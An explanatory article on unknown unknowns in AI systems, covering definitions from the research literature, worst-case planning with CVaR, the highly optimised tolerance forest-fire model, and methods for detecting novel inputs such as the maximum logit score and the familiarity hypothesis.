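# Unknown unknowns in AI systems, and how to build systems that withstand them

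## What counts as an unknown unknown

In artificial intelligence, an unknown unknown is a kind of case that a system gets wrong and that neither the system nor its designers had identified as uncertain. A known unknown is something they do not know but have identified as uncertain. American defence engineers used both phrases in the late 1960s. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous in February 2002, when he told reporters that there are things we know we do not know, but also things we do not know we do not know, and that the second kind tend to be the difficult ones.

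Engineers who know that a vehicle's camera performs badly in heavy rain can test it in the rain, add a radar or keep the vehicle parked, but they take no such steps for a weakness that nobody suspects.

Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or a web page, to one of a fixed set of classes. To build a classifier, people collect training data, meaning examples labeled with the right answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. The classifier gives each answer a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that is supposed to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. Some systems also check whether an input resembles the training data. A false alarm is a familiar input that the system rejects as new, and a miss is a new input that it accepts as familiar. A stricter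 check produces fewer misses but more false alarms.

### Three senses of the term

The narrowest definition of an unknown unknown is based only on the model's output. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses the term for cases in which a model is confident and wrong, and "known unknown" for cases in which its confidence is low. In an example from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), a model learns to tell cats from dogs using training data in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the model may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will label white dogs as cats with high confidence. White dogs are then a blind spot, a group of similar inputs on which the model systematically makes confident mistakes. An advantage of this definition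 is that anyone who knows the right answers can count the cases, but the threshold for "confident" is somewhat arbitrary, and the definition leaves out what the designers knew.

Thomas Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as aspects that its models do not capture. If a diagnostic program assigns a probability to each disease on its list, which of those diseases a patient has is a known unknown. A disease missing from the list is an unknown unknown for the program, even if doctors understand it well.

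Other writers mean a failure that the designers never thought of. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) connects unknown unknowns with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. The paper uses the term for future possibilities that are new in kind and hard or impossible to anticipate, even if they look obvious in hindsight. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) covers conditions "unanticipated by the designers or not covered by training data", a phrase that includes both unforeseen failures and gaps in the model.

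A gap in the model, a failure of foresight and a confident mistake often occur together, but they don't have to. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) lists the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel in the middle, among the new objects that automated cars may meet. Suppose a car's classifier has only two classes, pedestrian and cyclist. The model then has a gap, because it has no class for a Onewheel rider. If the engineers had seen such boards in the street and left them out as too rare, they did not fail to foresee them. The gap also may not cause a confident mistake, since the classifier may give 55% to pedestrian and 45% to cyclist, and the car may slow down because of that uncertainty.

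Now suppose the engineers add a Onewheel class, train it on daytime photographs, and record that dusk could cause trouble. One evening the classifier labels a rider a pedestrian with 99% confidence. The mistake is confident, but the model can represent the object and the designers had flagged the condition. Finally, suppose a rider falls off and the empty board rolls on across the lane. Nobody on the team had imagined this, yet the classifier's scores might be low enough for the car to brake. The hardest cases are those in which the model is confident and the designers had no reason to distrust it, and they often result from a gap in the model.

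### Dietterich's address and his nested spaces

Dietterich gave his 2017 paper as a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He worried that AI was moving into driving, surgery, stock trading, the power grid and weapons, where errors can kill people or wreck infrastructure. He divided the field's history by the kind of ignorance it dealt with. From 1958 to 1984, researchers worked mostly on known knowns, such as theorem proving and checkers, where a program has all the facts and is limited only by computing time. From about 1980, they turned to known unknowns and learned to assign probabilities to uncertain quantities, such as a patient's disease. He thought a third period, of unknown unknowns, had begun.

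A system may need protection against its operators' errors, badly stated goals, cyberattacks, mistakes in its model, and things its model omits. Dietterich concentrated on the last two and listed eight ideas for handling them. Four deal with known unknowns, and a common approach is to optimise against an imaginary adversary who can alter the numbers in the problem within a set limit. This protects a system against errors in quantities that its model already includes.

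Dietterich's other four ideas are for unmodelled aspects of the world. A system can try to detect inputs that its model does not fit. In his example, an insect classifier without this ability had to call every leaf and twig an insect. A system can also use causal models, which carry over to new settings as long as the causes stay the same. Its designers can expand the model, though each addition may introduce an error, or combine several methods in a portfolio. SATzilla, a program that chooses among different solvers for logic problems, solved 92% of a benchmark of 1,490 problems within the time limit, while the best single solver managed about 80%. Dietterich notes that this result does not transfer directly to classifiers, because a logic solver can check that it has found a solution, while a group of classifiers that disagree has no such check.

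In the 2024 talk Dietterich drew the problem as four regions, each inside the next:

- The task space holds what the system needs in order to do its job.
- The modelled space holds everything that its concepts and features can represent.
- The known space holds what the designers know.
- The possible space holds all further possibilities, and presumably has no bounds.

In a narrow AI system, the modelled space shrinks to the task space, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its classes. In the drawing, the Onewheel lies outside the modelled space but inside the known space if the engineers had seen one and left it out, and outside the known space if they had never heard of it. Confident mistakes have no separate region. The white dog, for example, is in the middle of the drawing, because the task was to tell dogs from cats and everyone involved knew that some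 dogs are white.

### Why no model is complete

Dietterich gives three reasons why we can't remove unknown unknowns by enlarging the model until it covers everything. Two of them come from early AI research on how a program should reason about actions.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to succeed. *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* (Tenenberg and Weber, 1992) retells the standard example, which it credits to the AI pioneer John McCarthy. A driver turns the key and expects the car to start, without knowing whether the battery has charge, whether the ignition works, or whether there is a potato in the tailpipe. Even a complete list of conditions could be too long to use, and the driver could not confirm every item on it. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) adds that a driver who checks the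 tailpipe cannot be sure it stays clear during the walk to the car's front door.

The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. In Thielscher's formal version, putting a potato into a car's tailpipe directly changes only the potato's location. The program derives the indirect effect, a clogged pipe, from a causal rule. This works well, but only for effects that someone has written rules for.

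A learned model does not depend on a handwritten list, so it may seem to escape. Dietterich's third reason applies to learning. He summarises the theory roughly as

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ size of the training data

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A model ten times as complex needs ten times as many examples to reach the same error rate, and a model of every aspect of the world would need an enormous number. As a rough summary the rule should not carry much numerical weight. It also leaves out a limit that matters more here: learning theory guarantees accuracy only when the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. More photographs of pedestrians and cyclists will lower the error on pedestrians and cyclists. They guarantee nothing about a Onewheel.

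### Why a confidence score does not reveal ignorance

A model that cannot cover everything would be more useful if it flagged inputs outside its range. A standard classifier's confidence score does this poorly because of how the classifier computes it.

The classifier first gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two classes, whose scores are a and b, the confidence in the first class is

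eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

Suppose the pedestrian score is 8 and the cyclist score is 2. The difference is 6, e⁻⁶ is about 0.0025, and 1 ÷ 1.0025 is about 0.9975, so the model's confidence in "pedestrian" is about 99.75%.

This calculation does not test whether the object belongs to either class. Scores of 1 and −5 also differ by 6 and also give 99.75%, although both are much lower. A Onewheel rider who looks somewhat more like a pedestrian than a cyclist can therefore receive the same confidence as an ordinary pedestrian. The shares cannot represent "neither". Even a tie, which gives each class 50%, means that the object is one of the two and is equally likely to be either.

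The calculation proves that a system can be highly confident about an unfamiliar object, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Dietterich observes that unfamiliar objects do sometimes get low scores. But Lakkaraju and colleagues treat confidence as typically uninformative for finding unknown unknowns, and the 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown* warns against equating the uncertain with the unknown. According to the survey, adding a "garbage" class for everything else is not sufficient either. One difficulty is that the builders can only fill that class with examples they have thought of.

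### Preparing for what nobody can name

A serious objection to preparing for unknown unknowns is that one has to know what something is to prepare for it, and then it is no longer an unknown unknown. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King wrote of the time before the wheel: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Lehman and colleagues quote them and call the attempt to formalise unknown unknowns near-paradoxical.

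The objection is right that nobody can put a probability on an individual event they cannot describe, but we can still say something about surprises as a group. Tenenberg and Weber make this point with the car. If it starts 95% of the time, then all the obstacles together, including potatoes and anything nobody has named, account for the other 5%. The driver can plan with that figure. If the attempts are independent, the car has about a 90% chance of starting twice in a row. This is a strong reply, though it relies on conditions staying the same. In the paper's example, the success rate drops to 70% in cold weather, so a record from a mild autumn would mislead a driver in January. The 5% also doesn't measure severity, since a failure to start and a fire under the bonnet would each count as one failure.

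People can also look for surprises, as Attenberg and colleagues did by paying strangers to find inputs that fool a model. Or they can test how a system copes with surprises that its designers have not seen. The US defence research agency DARPA did this from 2019 to 2023 in a programme called SAIL-ON. In earlier research, the people who built a system had often chosen its surprises too, so DARPA set up a firewall between ten teams that designed agents and six teams that evaluated them. At some point in a series of games, the evaluators changed something without telling the agent. In chess, for example, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay. Holder and colleagues report that good performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting the change accurately. Some agents carried on as before because their method did not rely on the detail that had changed. The surprises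 were new to the designers, but they came from human evaluators and fell into eight agreed types, so the designers roughly knew their range.

The remaining response is to limit the damage. Lehman and colleagues argue that some policies are more fragile than others, whatever surprise occurs. An aircraft with only enough fuel to reach its destination has a small advantage on a normal day, but one with fuel to spare has more options when an airport closes, a storm moves or something happens that no planner considered. Similarly, it is wise to leave an unfamiliar mushroom alone even if it resembles edible ones. Such caution has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. Spare fuel adds weight to every flight, and some of the mushrooms left in the forest were harmless. How much caution to accept depends on how bad the worst outcome is, which people can judge without identifying its cause.

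### What foundation models change

In 2017 Dietterich complained that AI systems failed mainly because they had a model of almost nothing. Foundation models have since closed much of the gap between what designers know and what their systems can represent. These models are large networks that developers train on very broad data, such as much of the text and images on the web, and then adapt to many tasks; the language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. In Dietterich's 2024 drawing, a foundation model's modelled space is nearly identical to the known space. A Onewheel could still be new to such a model, but the model should have the features to represent it and distinguish it from objects in its training data.

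Closing it does not make the model's judgements right. Dietterich warns on the same slide that the learned knowledge may be unreliable, and the white dog shows that a model can make confident mistakes about things it can represent. The AAAI talk *Teach AI What It Doesn’t Know* describes foundation models that produce overconfident errors and invented statements when their inputs drift away from the training data. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) credits foundation models for vision with major improvements in detecting novelty, but states that no method can guarantee to detect all of it.

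The range of possible situations also remains larger than the known range, and it keeps changing. Lehman and colleagues accept that broad training data may be enough for ordinary conditions, and that the failures of current models keep changing. They worry that users keep inventing new applications and attacks, and that the models' own output alters the digital world in which the models then have to work. For a freeway truck, safety engineers can write down an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the vehicle is meant to work, and go through its hazards one by one. Dietterich points out that a general-purpose model has no such domain except in narrow applications.

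## Designing for listed hazards: worst-case planning and the forest-fire model

When engineers can list the hazards a system will face (the situations likely to lead to harm), they can plan for the worst of them. They usually treat the design as an optimisation problem, looking for the plan that scores highest on some measure, such as profit or speed, within limits such as fuel or strength. Dietterich points out that the best plan often lies exactly on one of those limits, where the model is most likely to be wrong. For example, if a haulier loads a lorry to a bridge's calculated maximum, the crossing is safe only if the figures are exact.

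### Playing against an adversary

Robust optimisation treats such errors as the moves of an imaginary adversary. The planner sets a range for each uncertain number and chooses a plan, and the adversary then picks the values within those ranges that are worst for that plan. The planner looks for the plan that does best after the adversary has moved. If the adversary can set every number to its worst value at once, the resulting plan is often so cautious that it performs poorly. Planners therefore give the adversary a budget, which caps the sum of all the changes.

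Suppose a delivery round has three legs of 60 minutes, and each leg may run over by up to 20 minutes. If an adversary can delay every leg by the maximum, the planner must allow 240 minutes. If the adversary has a total delay budget of only 30 minutes, the planner must allow 210. By repeating the calculation with other budgets, the planner can see how much time each increase in protection adds.

Most people who train classifiers use a relative of this method. A learning algorithm with too much freedom can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones, so developers add a penalty for complexity, called regularisation. A linear support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Dietterich cites a 2009 proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that adding the penalty to this classifier is the same as training it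 against an adversary who may shift the training examples by a limited total distance, where the limit equals the strength of the penalty.

### The worst tenth of outcomes

When a plan has many steps, chance can make it turn out well or badly. Most planning methods maximise the average outcome, but a good average can hide the risk of a disaster. Dietterich gives the example of a conservation plan that has a good expected result even though the species goes extinct 25% of the time.

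Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a plan's worst outcomes. The planner chooses the fraction α that counts as "worst". At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the single worst outcome. In Dietterich's illustration, where higher numbers are better, the worst 10% of a plan's outcomes average 3.06. A plan chosen to maximise CVaR raises that average to 3.94 but loses a significant share of the very good outcomes.

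Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that this kind of caution also protects against errors in the model. They studied Markov decision processes, in which a system moves from state to state and the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the chosen action. In their analysis, an adversary may multiply these probabilities by any factors, provided that the new probabilities still add up to 1 and the product of the factors along any sequence of states does not exceed a budget, η. The expected result under the worst such distortion equals the CVaR with α = 1/η. Optimising for the worst 10% of outcomes is therefore the same as planning against an adversary with a budget of 10.

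Suppose a one-step plan has ten possible outcomes, each with probability 0.1. An adversary with a budget of 10 can multiply the probability of the worst outcome by 10, which raises it to 1 and reduces the others to 0. The expected result is the worst outcome, which is also the average of the worst 10%. With a budget of 5, the adversary can raise the probabilities of the two worst outcomes to 0.5 each, and the expected result is the average of the worst 20%.

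The adversary has to ration its budget across several steps. If the budget is 10 and the adversary uses a factor of 5 at the first step, it has a factor of 2 left for the rest of that path. Chow and colleagues contrast this with an earlier approach that produces very conservative plans because it allows the worst to happen at every step. They also devised an algorithm that finds approximately optimal plans, and tested it by planning routes across a grid with thousands of states.

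### What the adversary cannot change

The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so it cannot make an event possible if the model gives it zero probability. If the model has no state for a Onewheel, for example, the adversary has no probability to multiply. The budget can also be too small for events that the model does include. If the model puts the chance of a brake failure at one in a million and the true figure is one in a thousand, an adversary with a budget of 10 can raise the estimate only to one in 100,000. The adversary also cannot change the harm assigned to each outcome, so this method does not help a planner who has underestimated how bad a collision would be.

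Researchers have since applied CVaR to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) builds on methods that impose a CVaR limit while the program learns, and on studies of uncertainty that depends on the planner's own decisions. For example, a car that brakes hard may change how the drivers behind it behave. These methods still require someone to specify what can vary.

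### A forest planted for expected sparks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle used a toy model of a forest to study what happens when a design optimised for some hazards meets different ones. They stress that it is not a realistic model of forestry or of anything else. Highly optimised tolerance is their name for the state of systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to perform well despite the disturbances common in their surroundings.

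The forest is a square grid, 32 × 32 sites in the examples, and each site either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. It does nothing if the site is empty, but if the site holds a tree, it starts a fire that spreads between adjacent trees until the whole connected group has burned. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards. The designer knows how likely a spark is at each site, and in the examples most sparks fall near one corner.

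If a forester plants at random, more trees mean a higher yield only up to a critical density, about 59% on a large grid. Above that density, one connected group of trees stretches across the grid, and a single spark can destroy much of the forest. Carlson and Doyle compared this with a forest in which they added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. The designed forest could grow past the critical density and still reach yields above 0.9. Its trees stood in compact blocks separated by unbroken lines of empty sites, and the blocks were smaller where sparks were more common.

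Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best block sizes with calculus. Let p be the density of sparks in some part of the forest and s the area of a block there. Per unit of area, the expected loss to fire is p × s. The firebreaks cost an amount proportional to 1/√s, because small blocks have more edge for their area. With a constant k for the price of firebreaks, the designer wants to minimise

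p × s + k/√s

and the minimum lies where s is proportional to p^(−2/3). If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one region than in another, its blocks should be 100 times larger. Where the designer expects no sparks at all, the formula calls for no firebreaks.

This makes the forest vulnerable when the pattern of sparks changes. Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks start to fall evenly over a forest designed for a bell-shaped distribution, large fires become more frequent than small ones. The design is also sensitive to small flaws, since one tree in a firebreak lets fire through. A random forest has neither weakness, because its layout doesn't depend on where sparks fall or on any particular gap. However, its fires are much larger at the same density.

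### One firebreak or nine

The same trade-off appears in a single row of 100 sites. The forester expects sparks only in the first 10 sites, leaves site 11 empty as a firebreak, and plants the other 99. An expected spark burns 10 trees and leaves 89, but a spark beyond the firebreak burns those 89 and leaves only 10.

Now the forester instead leaves nine sites empty, at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Only 91 trees fit, but no block has more than 10 of them, so at least 81 survive wherever the spark falls. The extra firebreaks usually leave the forester with 82 trees instead of 89 after an expected spark, but they save more than 70 trees after an unexpected one.

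If every site on a given side of site 11 is equally likely to be hit, the layout with nine firebreaks is better on average once the chance of an unexpected spark beyond site 11 exceeds about 8%. A forester who has never thought of such a spark has in effect set that chance at zero.

CVaR would not correct the mistake. In the forester's model, one firebreak leaves 89 trees in every possible case, so the worst 10% of cases also average 89. With nine firebreaks, that average is 82. A planner who optimises CVaR will choose the single firebreak at any setting of α.

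### Robust yet fragile

Doyle and his collaborators call systems like this one "robust yet fragile". Alderson and Doyle, in *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?*, argue that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the system, the property that should stay the same, and the disturbances. The row with one firebreak keeps most of its trees when sparks land in the first 10 sites but loses most when they land elsewhere. Dietterich's 2024 talk applies the idea to engineered systems, including those with AI. Optimising for cost or weight pushes a design towards the edge of what is feasible, where a small change in operating conditions can cause a new kind of failure.

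A safeguard can itself cause a new failure. *Complexity and Robustness*, a University of California, Santa Barbara account of Carlson's research, gives the example of the airbag. It protects passengers in a fast head-on collision but endangers a small child in the front seat, even if the car is standing still. Engineers responded by adding sensors that estimate the passenger's size, which made the system still more complicated.

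Fragility can also develop without a designer. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated a population of up to 1,000 small forests that multiplied, mutated and competed for space. They scored one type, the "hares", on how many trees remained after a single random spark in each generation, and the other, the "tortoises", on the average over all possible sparks. The hares lost their firebreaks in the part of the grid where sparks were rare, grew more densely and took nearly all the space. When a spark landed there, all but a protected group of 50 hares died out. The tortoises then expanded until the hares recovered and crowded them out again.

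Developers who keep whichever version of a system did best in recent tests may select for hares if those tests contain few rare events. Selecting for tortoises is difficult because the tortoises in the model were scored using the true probability of every spark, and developers of real systems seldom know the true probability of each hazard.

### Safety margins

In the standard approach to safety-critical design, as Dietterich describes it, engineers list the known hazards, place a safety margin around each, and look for the best way to control the system without entering those margins. An automated car, for example, might have to stay at least 2 metres from any pedestrian. The margins allow for errors about listed hazards, such as a misjudged distance, but engineers can't place a margin around a hazard they haven't listed.

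Carlson and Doyle mention settling for less than the maximum yield as a more general kind of reserve. Newman and colleagues calculated how much yield this gives up. They objected that a forester who maximises average yield is indifferent between losing the whole forest once and losing a hundredth of it a hundred times. They therefore made the forester risk-averse, so that large losses counted more than in proportion to their size. The largest blocks shrank, and losses of the entire forest disappeared. On a grid of 128 × 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion.

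That is a small sacrifice, though Newman and colleagues note that it could be larger in other models. They also conjecture that smaller blocks would limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks and from changes in the pattern of sparks. This is plausible for their forest, where every site has some chance of a spark, however small. Risk aversion would not have helped the forester with the row of 100 sites, who assumed most of them had no chance of a spark. A rule limiting blocks to 10 trees would have helped, and it doesn't require estimating probabilities.

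Some loss of performance may be unavoidable when making a system more robust. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives mathematical and numerical evidence that networks with linear dynamics, in which responses are proportional to disturbances, cannot maximise both robustness and performance. This is compatible with the forest result, since a small move away from an optimum can sacrifice little performance even when no design can maximise both.

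### Disputes about the theory

Much of the criticism concerns a further claim, that optimisation can explain why the sizes of fires, power cuts and other disasters often follow a power law. In a power law, each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. Newman and colleagues calculated that in the two-dimensional forest, fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer when that size increases tenfold. For real forest fires the factor is about 3.

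In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle reply that the larger factor applies when firebreaks are plentiful. When firebreaks are scarce, another version of the theory gives a factor of about 3 and agrees well with data on wildfires, web file sizes and power cuts. This answers the objection but makes the match less impressive, because the theory can fit more than one factor.

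*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to obtain their own. The objection is weaker for the forest model, where geometry sets the relation between a block's edge and its area, and a bell-shaped distribution of sparks is enough to produce the power law. Self-organised criticality is a rival explanation, in which trees that sprout at random bring the forest to a critical state without any design. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) questions a different assumption, that one designer controls everything, and models many self-interested players who decide independently.

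These disputes matter less to system builders than they may seem to, because the row of 100 sites is fragile whichever theory of fire sizes is right. Carlson and Doyle themselves call the power law the least important feature of their designed forests.

### Modelling the causes

The forester could also model what causes the sparks. Suppose they fall in one corner of the forest because a railway runs past it. If the railway company moves the line, a forester who knows that trains cause the sparks can move the firebreaks before the first fire along the new route, while one who has recorded only where sparks fell will go on guarding the old corner.

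Dietterich recommends causal models for this reason, and researchers have worked out formal conditions under which such a model carries over from one setting to another. Causal models also tend to be more compact than models built on correlations, which can make them easier to learn from limited data, and they stay valid under more kinds of change. But they still depend on a list of causes, so a forester who models only fires started by trains has not planned for fires started by lightning.

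It is also hard to establish that a system that learns from data has found causes. The classifier that mistook white dogs for cats had found only a correlation. Dietterich's 2024 talk leaves open whether anyone can prove that a learned model is free of such correlations and that no hidden factor explains the relationships it found.

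## An insect classifier and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A system may be able to detect that an input is unlike its training data, even if the input is something its designers never listed. This is called novelty detection. Out-of-distribution detection is a broader term that also covers familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Dietterich illustrates the problem with his group's project at Oregon State University, a classifier for stream insects.

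The mix of insect species in a stream shows which pollutants have been in the water. The US Environmental Protection Agency therefore surveys stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies every year. Field workers catch the insects in a net, and experts identify each one to at least the genus level, which is slow and tedious. To automate the identification, entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds of insect, and researchers trained a classifier on photographs of them. The classifier was about 90% accurate.

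That figure applies only to insects of the 54 kinds. A net also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and other insects, and the United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect. The group had used discriminative training, the standard method, in which the algorithm learns only the boundaries between classes. Those boundaries divide the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so a photograph of a twig must fall into one of them, and the classifier labels it as an insect.

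The researchers hoped that unfamiliar items would fall near a boundary between classes, where confidence is low, so they tried rejecting low-confidence answers. This worked for some items, but a confidence score only compares the known classes with each other, so an unfamiliar item can still score high. When they set the threshold to make the false-alarm and miss rates equal, both were above 20%. In a sample of 900 insects of the known kinds and 100 other items, the system would reject more than 180 of the known insects and accept more than 20 of the other items.

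### A score and a threshold

Another approach is to put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector gives each input x a score A(x), which is higher for more unusual inputs. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, the classifier labels it. Lowering τ reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Dietterich's group tried this on a standard dataset of letters. They trained a detector on As and Bs only and tested whether it could tell new As and Bs from the letters C to Z. The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the training examples at random values of randomly chosen measurements until each example is alone. It does this many times. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so a low average number of splits means a high anomaly score. The detector worked better than a check based on the classifier's confidence,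 but it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the letters C to Z.

Detecting a new kind of input is easier if the system can wait for more data. It can then compare, say, its latest 100 inputs with the previous 100, and if many of the latest are of a new kind, the two groups will differ. An insect laboratory can usually wait that long, but a car has to respond to the first Onewheel it encounters.

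### Distance, reconstruction and the largest raw score

The simplest anomaly score is the distance to the nearest training example. If a program is trained on the petal and sepal lengths of two species of iris, a third species with much shorter petals will get a high score. Averaging the distances to several neighbours makes the score less sensitive to a single odd example. The local outlier factor divides that average by the neighbours' average distance to their own neighbours, so the same gap raises the score more where the data are dense.

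For photographs, researchers usually measure distances between features, which are the numbers a network computes from an image just before it scores the classes. The Mahalanobis method averages the features of each known class and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average, adjusting for how much features normally vary.

Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure reconstruction error. A network learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, and it should do this badly for images unlike its training data. NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s, used a network that predicted the steering angle and also rebuilt the camera image. A poor reconstruction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable. But a network with too much capacity learns to compress images in general, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones well too. Dietterich said in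 2024 that very few people can get this method to work.

The maximum logit method uses information that the confidence score discards. A logit is a raw score, and the method takes the largest one. In the earlier example of two objects with equal confidence, the largest logit is 8 for the ordinary pedestrian and 1 for the Onewheel rider, so a system with a threshold between 1 and 8 would accept the pedestrian and flag the rider.

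### Comparing the methods

To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers try every threshold and plot the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs rejected. The area under this curve is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

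Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, compared several scores on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network learned 80 of the classes, and the other 20 served as novel ones. These are averages over five different choices of the 20:

| Anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.717 |
| Entropy (how evenly confidence is spread over the classes) | 0.681 |
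| Highest confidence score | 0.675 |
| Isolation forest on the features | 0.510 |
| Local outlier factor on the features | 0.441 |

The isolation forest was little better than chance at telling novel images from familiar ones, and the local outlier factor tended to give familiar images higher anomaly scores than novel ones. Even the maximum logit ranked a familiar image as more anomalous than a novel one in more than a quarter of pairs.

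Garrepalli also measured how much better a detector could do with the same features by training one on labeled examples of the novel classes, which no deployed system would have. This "oracle" reached about 0.80, and only about 0.82 when the network itself had also learned the novel classes. Better scoring could therefore help somewhat on these small photographs, but much of the error would remain.

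### The familiarity hypothesis

Surprisingly, a single raw score works better than measuring distances over all the features. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation. A network learns features that respond to patterns useful for telling its classes apart, and each class's raw score is a weighted sum of those features. According to the hypothesis, the maximum logit method succeeds mainly because familiar features are absent from a novel image, not because the network detects anything new. If a network has never learned elephants, an elephant's head activates few of the network's features, and none of them registers the trunk and tusks as novel.

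This would also explain why distances fail to identify novel images. Training moves images of each known class away from the centre of the feature space into a cluster. Novel images activate fewer features, so most of them stay near the centre and are not outliers. In a test with six known classes, an image from a known class strongly activated about 10 features on average, and a novel image about 6.

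Dietterich and Guyer then checked whether the missing features belonged to the objects or to the background. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with labels showing which pixels belong to each object. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. Next they blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. Any feature whose value changed had to depend at least partly on the object.

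They then used these groups of features to calculate why the largest raw score varied across 857 photographs of the held-out classes. Nearly all the variation came from features that respond to a pattern on the object and raise a class's score. In the photograph with the strongest novelty signal, the absence of these patterns accounted for about 6.2 points of a total drop of 7.5. The blurring left the objects' outlines intact, so the experiment may not have detected features that respond only to shape.

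The hypothesis also led to three predictions, and all of them held:

- Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more features. With 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.
- Hiding part of a familiar object should cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
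- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis method. It did so on all five datasets, for example by 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This is weaker support, because the good performance of the maximum logit had prompted the hypothesis in the first place.

If the hypothesis is right, these detectors have a systematic weakness. An elephant with wings still has every feature that the elephant class's score depends on, so the classifier accepts it as an ordinary elephant. A photograph of a familiar object beside a novel one causes the same problem, because the familiar object keeps the score high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately, which would help with the two objects but not with the winged elephant.

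Novel classes that closely resemble known ones are difficult for a similar reason. A classifier tends to confuse them with the known classes at high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". This is a serious problem for the insect survey, because an unlisted species of stonefly looks much more like a listed one than a twig does.

### A guaranteed detection rate

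An AUROC does not determine where the laboratory should set its threshold. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to set it that guarantees a detection rate. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The method needs a clean sample that contains only known kinds, and an unlabeled sample from the field that also contains some novel items. It also needs an upper limit on α, the share of novel items in the field sample. Entomologists might know from experience, for example, that novel items make up at most 10% of a catch.

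The field sample is a mixture of known and novel items, and the clean sample shows how the known ones score. Subtracting one from the other reveals how the novel ones score. For any threshold,

share of novel items below it = (share of field sample below it − (1 − α) × share of clean sample below it) ÷ α

Suppose the field sample has 1,000 items, of which 100 are novel, and 860 of the 1,000 score below a threshold. In the clean sample, 95% score below it, so about 855 of the 900 known insects in the field sample should too. The other 5 must be novel. The system would therefore catch 95% of the novel items and raise 45 false alarms. The algorithm picks the highest threshold that achieves the target, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

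With large enough samples, the method has a chosen probability of finding a threshold that catches at least the promised share of future novel items. This holds even if the anomaly detector is poor, though a poor detector causes more false alarms. The samples may have to be very large. Suppose the laboratory aims to catch 95% of novel items, allows 5 percentage points for sampling error, and wants to be 95% sure of the result. By the paper's formula, each sample needs about 315,000 items if 10% of the field sample is novel, and about 35 million if 1% is.

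The formula overestimates how much data is needed. On five of eight test datasets, the detection rate came very close to 95% with between about 1,500 and 14,000 items. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on the six non-image datasets and was higher on the two image datasets. Overestimating α is safe as long as novel items tend to get higher scores than known ones, but overestimating it by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points.

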